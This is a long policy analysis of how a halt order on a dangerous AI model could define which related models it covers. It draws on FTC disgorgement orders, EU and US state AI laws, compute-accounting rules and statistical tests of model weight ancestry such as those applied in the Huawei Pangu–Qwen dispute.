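The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first ordered a company to destroy algorithms in 2019, in its case against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested data from Facebook users. Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* traces the remedy from that case to two later ones with nearly identical wording.

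Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever and used customers' photos to develop face recognition without proper consent. In 2021, the FTC ordered the company to delete its "Affected Work Product", defined as "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from the app's users. The order lists the company's other trading names, including Paravision, so Everalbum could not avoid it by using one of them.

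The 2022 case concerned WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight and collected their data without their parents' consent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) quotes the same wording, with the children's personal information in place of biometric data. According to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), WW had 90 days to destroy the affected models and confirm that it had done so in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

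The FTC's December 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, over face recognition in its shops, went further by covering third parties. Rite Aid had to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms developed from them, and direct third parties that had received them to do the same.

These orders are broad because they are meant to take away what a company gained by breaking the rules, whether or not the resulting model is dangerous. *Facial Recognition Tech and Biometrics Under Scrutiny at FTC* notes that the FTC did not allege that Everalbum had misused the face-recognition technology itself. One commissioner described the deletion as a penalty that made the company forfeit the fruits of its conduct. Destroying a harmless model along with the rest costs the company more money and gives other companies more reason to obey the law, but stopping a harmless model does nothing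 for a halt meant to contain a dangerous capability.

The WW order's wording is broader than Lina Khan's summary of it. Khan, who chaired the FTC in 2022, said in a statement published by the US Department of Justice that the order required the companies to "destroy any algorithms derived from" the data. But a developer can use data without deriving a model from it. If WW had trained an algorithm on adults' records and then tuned its settings by testing it on children's records, it would have developed the algorithm partly "using" the children's data, although the algorithm might contain almost no trace of it. The clause sets no minimum for how much of the development must involve the data.

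It is hard to know how far the FTC would have pressed this. JD Supra notes that the WW order does not indicate which algorithms it covered, or whether there were any. Everalbum's face-recognition models were an easy case because the company had trained them on the photos at issue. Neither order had to address a general-purpose model that draws on thousands of sources and then helps to build other models.

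### "In whole or in part" applied to Alder

The formula can be adapted to a halt in two ways. The first treats M as the tainted ingredient, so Alder must stop training any model it developed in whole or in part using M. The second, which is closer to the FTC's practice, treats M's training data as the ingredient. The table compares both with an order that simply names M, again assuming that Alder trains the student itself.

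| Relative | Order that names M | Developed in whole or in part using M | Developed in whole or in part using M's training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | covered if the name includes earlier versions | missed | covered |
| Sibling | missed | missed unless M helped to post-train it | covered |
| Continued model | covered until Alder renames it | covered | covered |
| Licensed copy | missed, as another firm holds it | missed, as another firm holds it | missed, as another firm holds it |
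| Student | missed | covered | unclear, as it used the data only through M |
| Successor | missed | covered if M did any work on it | covered |
| M-designed model | missed | covered | covered if Alder reuses the data |
| Ex-staff model | missed | missed, as another firm holds it | missed, as another firm holds it |

The clause about M misses the early checkpoint and the sibling, which may be among the most dangerous of the eight. Alder made both from M's base model, without using M. An ingredient clause covers only what is made from the ingredient, not what the ingredient itself came from. This does no harm in a privacy case, because the wrong began with the data. In a halt, M is only the model in which somebody measured the danger, and much of the dangerous ability may already have been in the base model. The order would therefore also have to name the base model as an ingredient.

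The clause puts almost no limit on which later models an order covers. OpenAI generated some of GPT-6 Astra's training data with earlier models, so an order against any one of them would have covered Astra, even if that model had supplied only a thousandth of the data. Help with code would count too, so the clause would stop even Alder's small model for sorting support tickets.

The formula also sets no generation after which a model's connection to M is too weak to count. If M writes some of its successor's training code, and the successor then generates practice tasks for the model after it, a court could well find that Alder developed that third model "in part using" M. Within a year or two, an order worded this way could amount to a halt on everything Alder trains, and Alder would lose the narrowness that makes a lineage-bound halt worth having.

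The version about training data covers the early checkpoint, the sibling and the successor, and no one has to show that M worked on the successor. But a developer's models draw on much the same crawl of the public web, so the order would cover nearly all of Alder's models from the first day, dangerous or not. The FTC avoided this problem because it could identify the records that each company should never have used. To be as precise, a halt would have to identify the data that gave M its dangerous ability, such as a particular set of reinforcement-learning tasks in hacking. That may be possible for some abilities, but those that emerge from general training may not come from any specific set of data.

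Both versions bind only Alder, so neither covers the licensed copy. An order modelled on Rite Aid's would at least require Alder to tell the licensee to stop. The licensee would have to comply only if its contract with Alder required it or the government issued the licensee an order as well.

The sworn statement in the FTC's method would help any halt, however wide its scope, because it makes the company search its own records and puts somebody at risk of prosecution for a false answer. An OpenAI executive with access to the training logs could state under oath whether GPT-6.2 Sol descends from GPT-6 Astra, since the logs record weight ancestry. A sworn statement works less well for "in part", because few companies record every time an engineer asks a model for help. An executive could honestly swear only that the company had found no such use.

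A halt should also not copy the FTC's remedy of destroying the model. Destroying M's weights would prevent Alder from training them further, but it would also remove the evidence of how the dangerous ability arose and make it impossible to compare a suspected relative with M.

### Laws aimed at running systems

Legislatures have also written stop provisions, most of them to address a different problem. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements to stop anything, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

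The provisions Perez quotes are aimed at systems in use. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", and a Korean law provides for emergency shutdown of "intelligent information services". In each case the operator stops a running system, and the button works the same way whatever models the system descends from. Perez, too, focuses on systems already in operation and treats proposals to slow the development of new ones as a separate matter. The US executive order of June 2026 on frontier AI goes further, stating that its provisions do not authorise any mandatory licensing of "the development" of new models.

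California's SB 1047, which Perez mentions and which the governor vetoed in 2024, was unusual in covering training. It would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of that model and its derivatives under the developer's control. The bill therefore had to define a derivative, and its drafters based the definition partly on the amount of computation used in fine-tuning.

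The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July 2026, does not define a model lineage. It applies to any AI system whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company running the system to cut off users, stop inference or shut the system down. The listed actions do not include stopping a training run.

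The bill doesn't specify whether a modified model's development cost includes its parent's. If it does, Alder's licensed copy is over the threshold from the start. If only new computation counts, the student, which took 4% as much computation as M, would be over the threshold only if M had cost more than $2.5 billion. The Secretary could settle this in one of the yearly updates to the definition that the bill provides for.

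The bill defines the company more carefully than it defines the model. It covers only companies that offer the system to third parties and that, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. Affiliates include any entity under common control, so Alder could not fall below that threshold by moving M into a subsidiary. A new company founded by Alder's former staff would be exempt until its revenue reached the threshold. A developer of any size that kept its model for internal use would also be exempt, so the bill would not have applied to Astra during OpenAI's pauses in August 2026.

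One of the milder responses the bill lists is moving operations to "an earlier version of such technology". This is ordinary good practice when a system begins to malfunction after an update. After M crosses a capability threshold, however, the earlier version is the early checkpoint, which may be only a few training steps away from the same dangerous ability.

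## When a modified model counts as a new one in EU and US state law

AI laws in the European Union and several American states attach duties to each model, such as documenting it, assessing its risks and reporting serious incidents. Officials have therefore had to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Lawmakers did not write these duties to stop training, but the resulting rules are the most exact so far on this question. Most of these rules depend on how much computation went into training.

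### The same developer, the same model

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. It sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. M's training took fifty times that amount. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate such models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

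The Act says that firms may fine-tune existing models "into new models" but doesn't specify when a modified model counts as new. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the treatment of modified models among the EU's 2026 amendments to the Act. It also gives 2026 dates for the guidelines, probably by mistake, since the Commission's text is dated 18 July 2025.

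The Commission acknowledges that distillation, quantisation and merging make it hard to tell one model from another, so it interprets "model" broadly. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with its large pretraining run and including any later work on the model by the provider or on the provider's behalf, both before and after release.

Under this life-cycle rule, M, the sibling, the continued model, the early checkpoint and Alder's base model count as one model because they all follow from the same pretraining run. The rule covers the sibling without anyone having to name the base model, which the FTC's formula, "in whole or in part using", could not do when M was the ingredient. The life-cycle rule is also fairly precise. It excludes a small model that Alder trains from scratch to sort support tickets, even if M wrote some of the code, because that model has its own pretraining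 run.

The successor stays outside for the same reason, although it is probably at least as capable as M. The student is harder to place. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make a model's boundaries unclear, which suggests that a student Alder makes from M is a further development of M. But if Alder starts the student from random weights and trains it in its own large run, the student has a separate beginning. Alder could similarly argue that the continued model's 2×10²⁶ FLOP of general training is a new pretraining run. That argument is weak because the rule covers "any subsequent development", but the Commission sets no minimum size for a run that starts a new model.

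### The one-third rule for other firms

A firm that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator for such a change is that the modification takes more than a third as much computation as the original model's training. For M, the line is

⅓ × 5×10²⁶ ≈ 1.7×10²⁶ FLOP.

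The continued model takes 2×10²⁶ FLOP of further training, 40% of M's total. If another firm does this training, it becomes the provider of a new model, but if Alder does it, the result is still M, even if the data, weights and abilities are identical. *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, confirms that no later work by the original provider, however large, produces a new model.

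The licensee uses 1×10²⁵ FLOP to train its copy, or 2% of M's total, and would have to use about 17 times as much before the Commission presumed that it had made a new model. It can also be hard to tell who did the training, for example when a customer supplies the data and the original developer runs the fine-tuning on its own servers. The Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights, and in that arrangement the change might count as Alder's. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes later guidance from the Commission's AI Office that also links a modifier's duties to its operational control.

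The cutoff for a new model falls sharply if the licensee doesn't know how much computation M took and can't estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, the Commission then uses a third of the 10²⁵ threshold, or about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP. The training done on the licensed copy is three times that cutoff, so whether the licensee has made a new model depends on whether Alder has told it how much computation M took. An estimate can also change the result, because the Commission accepts errors of up to 30%. If the firm training the continued model estimated M's computation at 6.2×10²⁶ FLOP, which is within that margin, the cutoff would be about 2.1×10²⁶ FLOP. The firm's 2×10²⁶ FLOP of training would then fall below the cutoff and no longer make a new model.

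The Commission chose a proportion because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more computation than training a small one on it. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models* records that an earlier draft set a fixed threshold of roughly 3×10²¹ FLOP, which the licensed copy would have passed more than 3,000 times over. Under the final version, nearly everyone who adapts a model avoids becoming a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers who become providers as exceptional, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* reports that the Commission expects few of them.

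A third of the original compute is too high a bar for detecting a dangerous change. Alder turned its base model into M with 1×10²⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning, only a quarter of the 4×10²⁶ used to train the base. If another firm had licensed the base and done the same work, it would have created a model above the trigger without passing the Commission's line. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission assesses each case individually. It could therefore still find a significant change below the line, but it would first have to know about the new ability.

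Firms that modify a model in turn could also each stay below the one-third threshold. The Commission compares "the modification" with the original model and doesn't explain how to add up successive modifications by different firms. One firm could add 1.5×10²⁶ FLOP to M and pass the result to a second firm, which could add the same amount. Together they would have increased M's training compute by 60%, but neither would have passed the threshold.

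### Models "similarly safe" to one already assessed

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice describes one way for providers to meet their duties on systemic risk, and it relies more on similarity than on descent. Under its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*), a developer must carry out a full risk assessment before it releases a model but need not repeat parts of earlier assessments of that model that are still appropriate. The life-cycle rule treats the sibling and the continued model as the same model as M, so Alder could reuse much of its work on M for them.

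The code also relaxes some requirements for models that are "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Signatories must normally have outside experts evaluate a model, but the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* article on Kris Yotam's wiki explains that they can skip this step for a similarly safe model. The comparison depends partly on benchmark scores. Signatories may also not have to publish a summary of such a model's risk report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A model trained from scratch could qualify, but a fine-tuned copy should not if it scored much higher than its parent on dangerous tasks.

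A halt could reverse the test and cover any model "similarly dangerous" to M. This would cover the successor, which the life-cycle rule misses, but only after Alder had trained it enough to test, as with a capability floor. The code requires signatories to run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at points they set in advance by training computation, stage of development or elapsed time. Alder could use this schedule to test the successor after every 5×10²⁵ FLOP, for example, and stop when its scores came close to M's.

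Similarity can also increase a signatory's duties. A signatory listing the risks of one model must consider serious incidents involving similar models, and such incidents can require it to reassess its whole safety framework. An incident with M could therefore lead to a review of the sibling, but the review would not automatically stop the sibling's training.

### California's two attempts

California's legislature first tried to define a modified model in SB 1047, which was vetoed. According to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, a "covered model" was at first one whose training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10²⁵ FLOP produced another covered model if the fine-tuning also met a lower cost threshold. A covered model fine-tuned with less compute was a "covered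 model derivative", as was an unmodified copy.

The bill's threshold for M was 3×10²⁵ FLOP, or 6% of M's computation, much lower than the EU's threshold of a third. Because the bill's threshold was a fixed number, it would have been a smaller share of the computation for larger models. The two thresholds are equal for a model that took 9×10²⁵ FLOP. The bill made no exception for the original developer, so the continued model would have been a new covered model even if Alder did the further training. The licensed copy would have been a derivative. In its analysis of an earlier version of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a trained model. A student model that began from random weights was therefore neither a fine-tuned version of M nor a derivative.

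This division worked in SB 1047 because the bill regulated covered models and derivatives alike. A halt on "M and its derivatives" that used the same definitions would stop covering the continued model once its additional training reached 3×10²⁵ FLOP. The bill's shutdown clause listed the training of a covered model but only the operation of its derivatives. If Alder had fine-tuned M with 1×10²⁵ FLOP after a shutdown order, a court would have had to decide whether Alder was still training M or was making a derivative.

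The law that California did enact, SB 53 of September 2025, has a simpler test. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. M's 5×10²⁶ FLOP therefore count toward the total of any model that starts from its weights. The licensed copy has a total of 5.1×10²⁶ and the continued model 7×10²⁶. The sibling has at least 4×10²⁶ from the base model. A developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into steps, because the compute from each step is added to the total.

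The total determines whether a model is a frontier model, but SB 53 places its duties on the developer. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes a frontier developer as one that trained or began training such a model, with further duties for those that earn more than $500 million a year. The definition in the statute also depends on how much computation the developer itself used or intends to use. The licensee contributed only 1×10²⁵ FLOP, so it would not become a frontier developer, even though the model it was working on would be a frontier model.

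SB 53 distinguishes between old and new models in one place, where it requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The statute gives no figure for "substantially", so Alder would be the first to judge whether the continued model qualifies. This uncertainty matters little for reporting, because a cautious company can publish an extra report, but in a halt Alder would have a strong incentive to choose the reading that let it keep training.

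The student falls outside SB 53 at 2×10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. The bill's sponsors dropped foundation models below the threshold to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The threshold could still change. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page includes a provision requiring the department to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

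### New York's distillation clause and Illinois's audits

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million of computation to train. It also covered any student model that a developer distilled from one of those, if the computation for the student cost more than $5 million. If Alder paid the same price per operation for M and for the student, the student would have cost 4% as much as M, which is more than $5 million if M cost more than $125 million.

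The clause defined distillation as using a larger model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. This definition would probably exclude a student that learned only how M talks to customers, which is sensible, but it might also exclude a student as large as M. Before signing the act in December 2025, the governor agreed amendments with the legislature that brought it closer to SB 53, so it is safer to treat the clause as a drafting example than as current law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

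Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor with access to training records could check whether one model started from another's weights, which is hard for outsiders to establish. But the audits serve the law's own safety duties and happen only once a year, while a halt would need an answer within days.

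### What the count leaves out

A rule based on computation also needs instructions for counting it. The Commission's general principle is that a provider should count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. When a developer merges models or starts from existing weights, it has to include the computation that produced them. It also has to include the computation used to generate private training data, even for samples it discards, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten counts the computation for all 100.

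The Commission then lists exceptions. A developer need not count the computation used to train the teacher, generate public synthetic data, run evaluations or failed experiments, or do research that improved the model only by teaching the engineers something. The student's total therefore excludes the 5×10²⁶ FLOP used to train M but includes the computation used to generate M's answers.

Generating the student's training data can take more computation than training the student. The Commission estimates the computation for training an ordinary dense model as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or pieces of words. Generating a token takes about a third as much computation per parameter as training on one. If M has ten times as many parameters as the student, generating the data takes 2 × 10P × D = 20PD, more than three times the student's own 6PD. Suppose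 the student trains only on M's answers, and once on each token. Its 2×10²⁵ FLOP of training then grows to about 8.7×10²⁵, just below 10²⁶. If Alder discards half of the answers, M has to generate twice as many, and the total is about 1.5×10²⁶. Under these counting rules, whether the student passed a 10²⁶ line would depend partly on how many answers Alder discarded.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues for removing most of these exceptions. Its main rule is to count everything the developer spends on a project, including spending on teacher models and on versions it trained and then dropped. DeepSeek's reported direct development costs of under $6 million for its V3 model left out the cost of the R1 teacher that had improved it. Industry guidance from the Frontier Model Forum would let developers omit discarded branches, which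 Casper and colleagues regard as a loophole.

Counting the teacher's compute would bring the student to 5.2×10²⁶ FLOP, above every threshold discussed so far. But it would also put a tiny student that took 10²² FLOP to train and only sorts support tickets above those thresholds. The count would no longer reflect how much the student had learned, which varies widely from one distillation to another. It could also include the same compute twice. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model and then used an R1-type model to teach the final V3, so adding the teacher's full total to V3's would double-count the base model's compute.

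The rule would also cover a student only if the teacher's developer made it. Casper and colleagues count the costs a developer incurs through its own activities, purchases and partnerships. A rival that bought M's answers would count the price of the queries but not the cost of Alder's training of M. It could also leave out a model it downloaded for free. This is reasonable for measuring a company's investment, but a student's abilities don't depend on who paid to train its teacher.

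Two other proposals from Casper and colleagues would work well in a halt. Companies in a formal partnership would count as one developer, so they couldn't divide a run between them. A developer would also have to count its own open releases from about the previous six months. Without that rule, Alder could publish its base model and then build on it without counting the computation used to train it. Casper and colleagues also want developers to file itemised reports that auditors can check. To complete one honestly, Alder would have to list starting checkpoints, teacher models and abandoned branches, which is most of what an official would need to draw M's family tree. The abandoned branches matter especially because each one that Alder kept on disk is a sibling of M.

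Even a perfect count of training compute measures only the effort put into a model. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that thresholds designed around pretraining would weaken as developers found other ways to improve models, such as longer reasoning at the time of use. California and the Commission partly address this by including reinforcement learning in the total, but that doesn't help when a developer gives an unchanged model better tools or lets it reason for longer. Under Sun and colleagues' proposed definition, such additions change the AI system but not the model.

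### Using these definitions to stop training

The table treats each definition as the scope of a halt on M and assumes that Alder trains the student.

| Relative | Same model as M under the EU guidelines | M or its derivative under SB 1047 | Above SB 53's 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | yes | only if it counts as a copy of M | yes, unless saved in the first fifth of training |
| Sibling | yes | no, as it derives from the base model | yes |
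| Continued model | yes if Alder trains it, no if another firm does | no, once the new training reaches 3×10²⁵ | yes |
| Licensed copy | yes, unless the licensee can't estimate M's computation | yes, but the shutdown clause misses it in another firm's hands | yes |
| Student | unclear | no | no, unless the count includes M's training or enough discarded data |
| Successor | no | no | yes |
| M-designed model | no | no | depends on its size |
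| Ex-staff model | no | no | depends on its size |

SB 53's threshold covers the most related models because it applies regardless of which model another was built from. A halt based on it would also stop every other large model, Alder's or a competitor's, so the threshold can't define a lineage by itself. The EU's life-cycle rule comes closest to a usable definition for work inside Alder, since it covers the early checkpoint, the sibling and the continued model together. Casper and colleagues raise the possibility of regulating "model families" instead of single models, for much the same reason, but leave the details to others.

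Using these definitions in a halt would reverse the incentives they create. Under the AI Act, a firm that makes a new model takes on new duties, so it has a reason to stay below the one-third threshold. Under the halt, a new model would be exempt, which would give the firm a reason to exceed the threshold. Alder could license M to an independent company, which could train it with a further 1.7×10²⁶ FLOP and produce a model that was outside the halt and probably more capable than M. The guidelines would cover this arrangement only if the company was acting on Alder's behalf.

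A halt should therefore cover any model that started from M's weights, however much additional training it has had. Under the guidelines, when a modifier becomes the provider of a new model based on one with systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new model also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier has to document only its own changes, but the presumption applies to the whole model. A halt could use the same presumption without the one-third condition.

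The Commission's procedure for contesting a classification would also work well for a halt. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than its computation suggests, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't use safeguards as grounds for avoiding classification. Under a halt, Alder could use this procedure to get an exemption for a harmless licensed copy that only summarises contracts, if testing showed that the copy had lost M's dangerous ability. Alder's safeguards would be relevant to a separate decision about when training could resume.

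Computation is more practical to use than capability because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The Commission expects providers to do so before a large pretraining run, and to notify it within two weeks if they foresee passing 10²⁵ FLOP. Officials would thus learn of the successor's planned 6×10²⁶ FLOP before any test could measure its abilities. The threshold may change, since LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of it among the Commission's plans for the year. A halt order would therefore work better with its own threshold, fixed on the day it is issued.

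The order would also have to drop an exclusion in the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act, and the Commission counts some internal uses as placing a model on the market, such as use in a process essential to a service the company sells. But the models a halt most needs to cover are those still in training, and they usually have no such use yet.

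## The dispute over whether Huawei's Pangu was built on Alibaba's Qwen

A halt that covers every model started from M's weights requires someone to establish where a model's weights came from, even if its maker denies the connection. In July 2025 an anonymous group accused Huawei of building a Pangu model from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei denied it. The dispute remains unresolved, even though anyone could download both models and compare them. Researchers have since developed better tests of ancestry, which can identify some of a model's relatives with great confidence but cannot identify others.

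### The accusation and the denial

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture of experts with 72 billion parameters, on 30 June 2025. *Pangu Pro MoE* (Pangu Team, 2025) describes a design that groups the experts, because in ordinary mixtures some experts are used far more often than others. On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* on GitHub. The paper accused Huawei of "upcycling" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which means copying a dense model's weights into a mixture of experts and training the result further. The paper lists six names, but TMTPost (2025) describes its author as an unnamed person who claims to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

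HonestAGI compared the models' attention matrices, which come in four kinds in each layer (query, key, value and output). For each matrix it computed the standard deviation of the weights, or how widely they spread around their average. Plotting this figure from the first layer to the last gave four curves for each model. HonestAGI then rescaled the curves so that only their shape mattered, and calculated the correlation between Pangu's and Qwen's. The correlations were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models in the comparison scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

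Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied the next day that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab acknowledged using other developers' open-source code, in line with the relevant standards. This acknowledgement is weak evidence for either side, since a company can reuse the code that runs a model without copying the model's weights.

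The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder found an archived copy in the Wayback Machine. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) write in *modelDNA* that the dispute played out in the international press without a neutral party repeating the calculations. A February 2026 version of *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) still listed Pangu Pro MoE as being of "unclear origin".

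### How often unrelated models match

A correlation of 0.927 means little until one knows how often unrelated models score as high. Twelve models make only 66 pairs, and several of the twelve came from the same family. Pairs within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so a low score doesn't rule out a connection. Pangu's score is only slightly above the top of that range. The sample is also too small to reveal a rare coincidence, because even if 66 independent pairs had produced no false match, the true false-match rate could be above 4%.

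*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* suggests that the curves reflect a model's architecture and training procedure as well as its history. Two companies that set their starting weights and learning rates in similar ways might therefore get similar curves without sharing any weights. The paper also warns that its method may not work for models with fewer than a billion parameters, where chance resemblances are more likely, but Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B are far larger.

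Some other similarity measures regularly produce false matches. *FNF* (2026) examined centred kernel alignment, which compares how two models represent the same inputs, and found high scores even for clearly unrelated models. Zhang and Goldstein saw the same problem with a method based on this measure. It scored some pairs of layers from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B above 0.9, although the two models have no known connection.

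HonestAGI's own method has done much better in later testing. Zhang and Goldstein report that it classified 99.6% of cases correctly on LeaFBench, a benchmark for such methods. This makes the Pangu result harder to dismiss as an artefact. The result is probably enough to justify inspecting Huawei's training records, but it doesn't prove the accusation, because 0.927 is a similarity score, not a probability. HonestAGI also accused Huawei of fabricating its account of how it developed the model, which no correlation between weights could establish.

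### Testing for a common random start

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, replaced the similarity score with a statistical test of whether two models began from separate random weights. If they did, the test's results follow a known distribution, so an inspector can calculate how unlikely a given result would be.

The calculation relies on the positions of a model's hidden units. Each layer contains thousands of units, each with its own weights. Neither random starting weights nor ordinary training favours any position, so unit 1 in one model is no more likely to resemble unit 1 in a separately trained model than to resemble unit 5,000. But fine-tuning changes each unit gradually and leaves it in the same position. The test pairs each unit in the first model with a similar unit in the second and checks whether the paired units are in the same positions.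 If the models are unrelated, every possible ordering is equally likely.

Suppose an inspector compares M with the licensed copy, and that the layer in question has only six units. M's units 1 to 6 pair with the copy's units 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 5. Two units are each one place out, so the squared differences in position (d²) add up to 2. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two orderings agree, is

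ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.94.

Of the 720 possible orderings of six units, only the perfect ordering and the five that swap one pair of neighbours score this high, so the p-value is 6/720, or about 0.008. Suppose the inspector then compares M with the ex-staff model, and M's units pair with units 3, 5, 1, 6, 2 and 4. The squared differences add up to 34 and the correlation is only 0.03. Exactly half of the 720 orderings score at least that high, so the p-value is 0.5 and the inspector has found no sign of a connection.

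The p-value is the probability that two unrelated models would produce an ordering at least this close to a perfect match. It isn't the probability that the two models are unrelated, which also depends on the other evidence. Screening 10,000 unrelated models and flagging every p-value below 0.01 would produce about 100 false matches on average, so a wide search needs a much stricter cutoff. The test can reach much smaller p-values on real models because they have far more units and it can combine results from many layers. If a second six-unit layer also gave 0.008, the combined p-value would fall to about 0.0007.

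Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 7B, which make 210 pairs. Their main tests found all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for a computer's standard number format to hold. Among the 141 unrelated pairs, a cutoff of 0.01 would produce one or two false matches on average. The tests even linked Llama 2 to Llemma, a mathematics model descended from it through 750 billion tokens of further training, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself.

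They also trained two models on the same data, with the same architecture but different random starts, and compared them at four points in training. Four tests at each point gave 16 p-values. The lowest was 0.027, which is unremarkable among 16 results. Shared data and methods alone did not make the models look related.

The exact test requires both models to have the same architecture, so it would not work on Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for models with different architectures. It pairs the units in two separate ways and checks whether the pairings agree. Its results lack the same mathematical guarantee, but on the 141 unrelated pairs they behaved much like true p-values. The test also showed which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had kept when pruning it to make Llama 3.2 3B.

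Zhang and Goldstein compare models through their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word or piece of a word inside a model. Their method works even when the models divide text into different pieces, as Pangu and Qwen do. It correctly linked Qwen1.5-MoE to the dense model from which Alibaba had upcycled it, the same kind of conversion that HonestAGI alleged. The p-value was about 10⁻³⁶¹⁰⁴⁹, which rules out chance but not a mistake such as comparing the wrong file.

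Bin Adil and Aamir turned several published methods into a tool that reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model instead of downloading all of it. It correctly identified the parents of 13 models and made no false match in 107 comparisons with unrelated ones, though with so small a sample the true rate of false matches could still be nearly 3%. The tool can also estimate each parent's share of a merged model. For one model whose maker had published the shares as 36%, 34% and 30%, its estimates were within about one percentage point. If a halt covered merged models only above a certain share of M, an inspector could use such estimates, provided they knew which other parents to consider.

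Substantial changes to a network's structure weaken these comparisons. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool didn't match SOLAR 10.7B to Mistral 7B, even though SOLAR's makers built it by expanding Mistral from 32 layers to 48. Zhang and Goldstein's method found the connection and showed which of Mistral's layers the makers had used twice. A negative result is therefore much weaker evidence than a positive one, especially if the developer had a reason to hide the model's origin.

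### Tests that use only a model's answers

An inspector often can't obtain a suspect model's weights, because the company sells access to the model without releasing them. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, developed a test that doesn't need the weights and instead uses the order of the training data. A language model retains text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on, and traces of this pattern survive fine-tuning.

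To test the licensed copy, Alder would measure the probability it assigns to passages from M's training data, then check whether passages that came later in M's training tend to get higher probabilities. Developers normally shuffle their data randomly, so an unrelated model should show no such trend, even if it was trained on the same passages in another order. The correlation for a real descendant is tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes statistically clear with enough passages.

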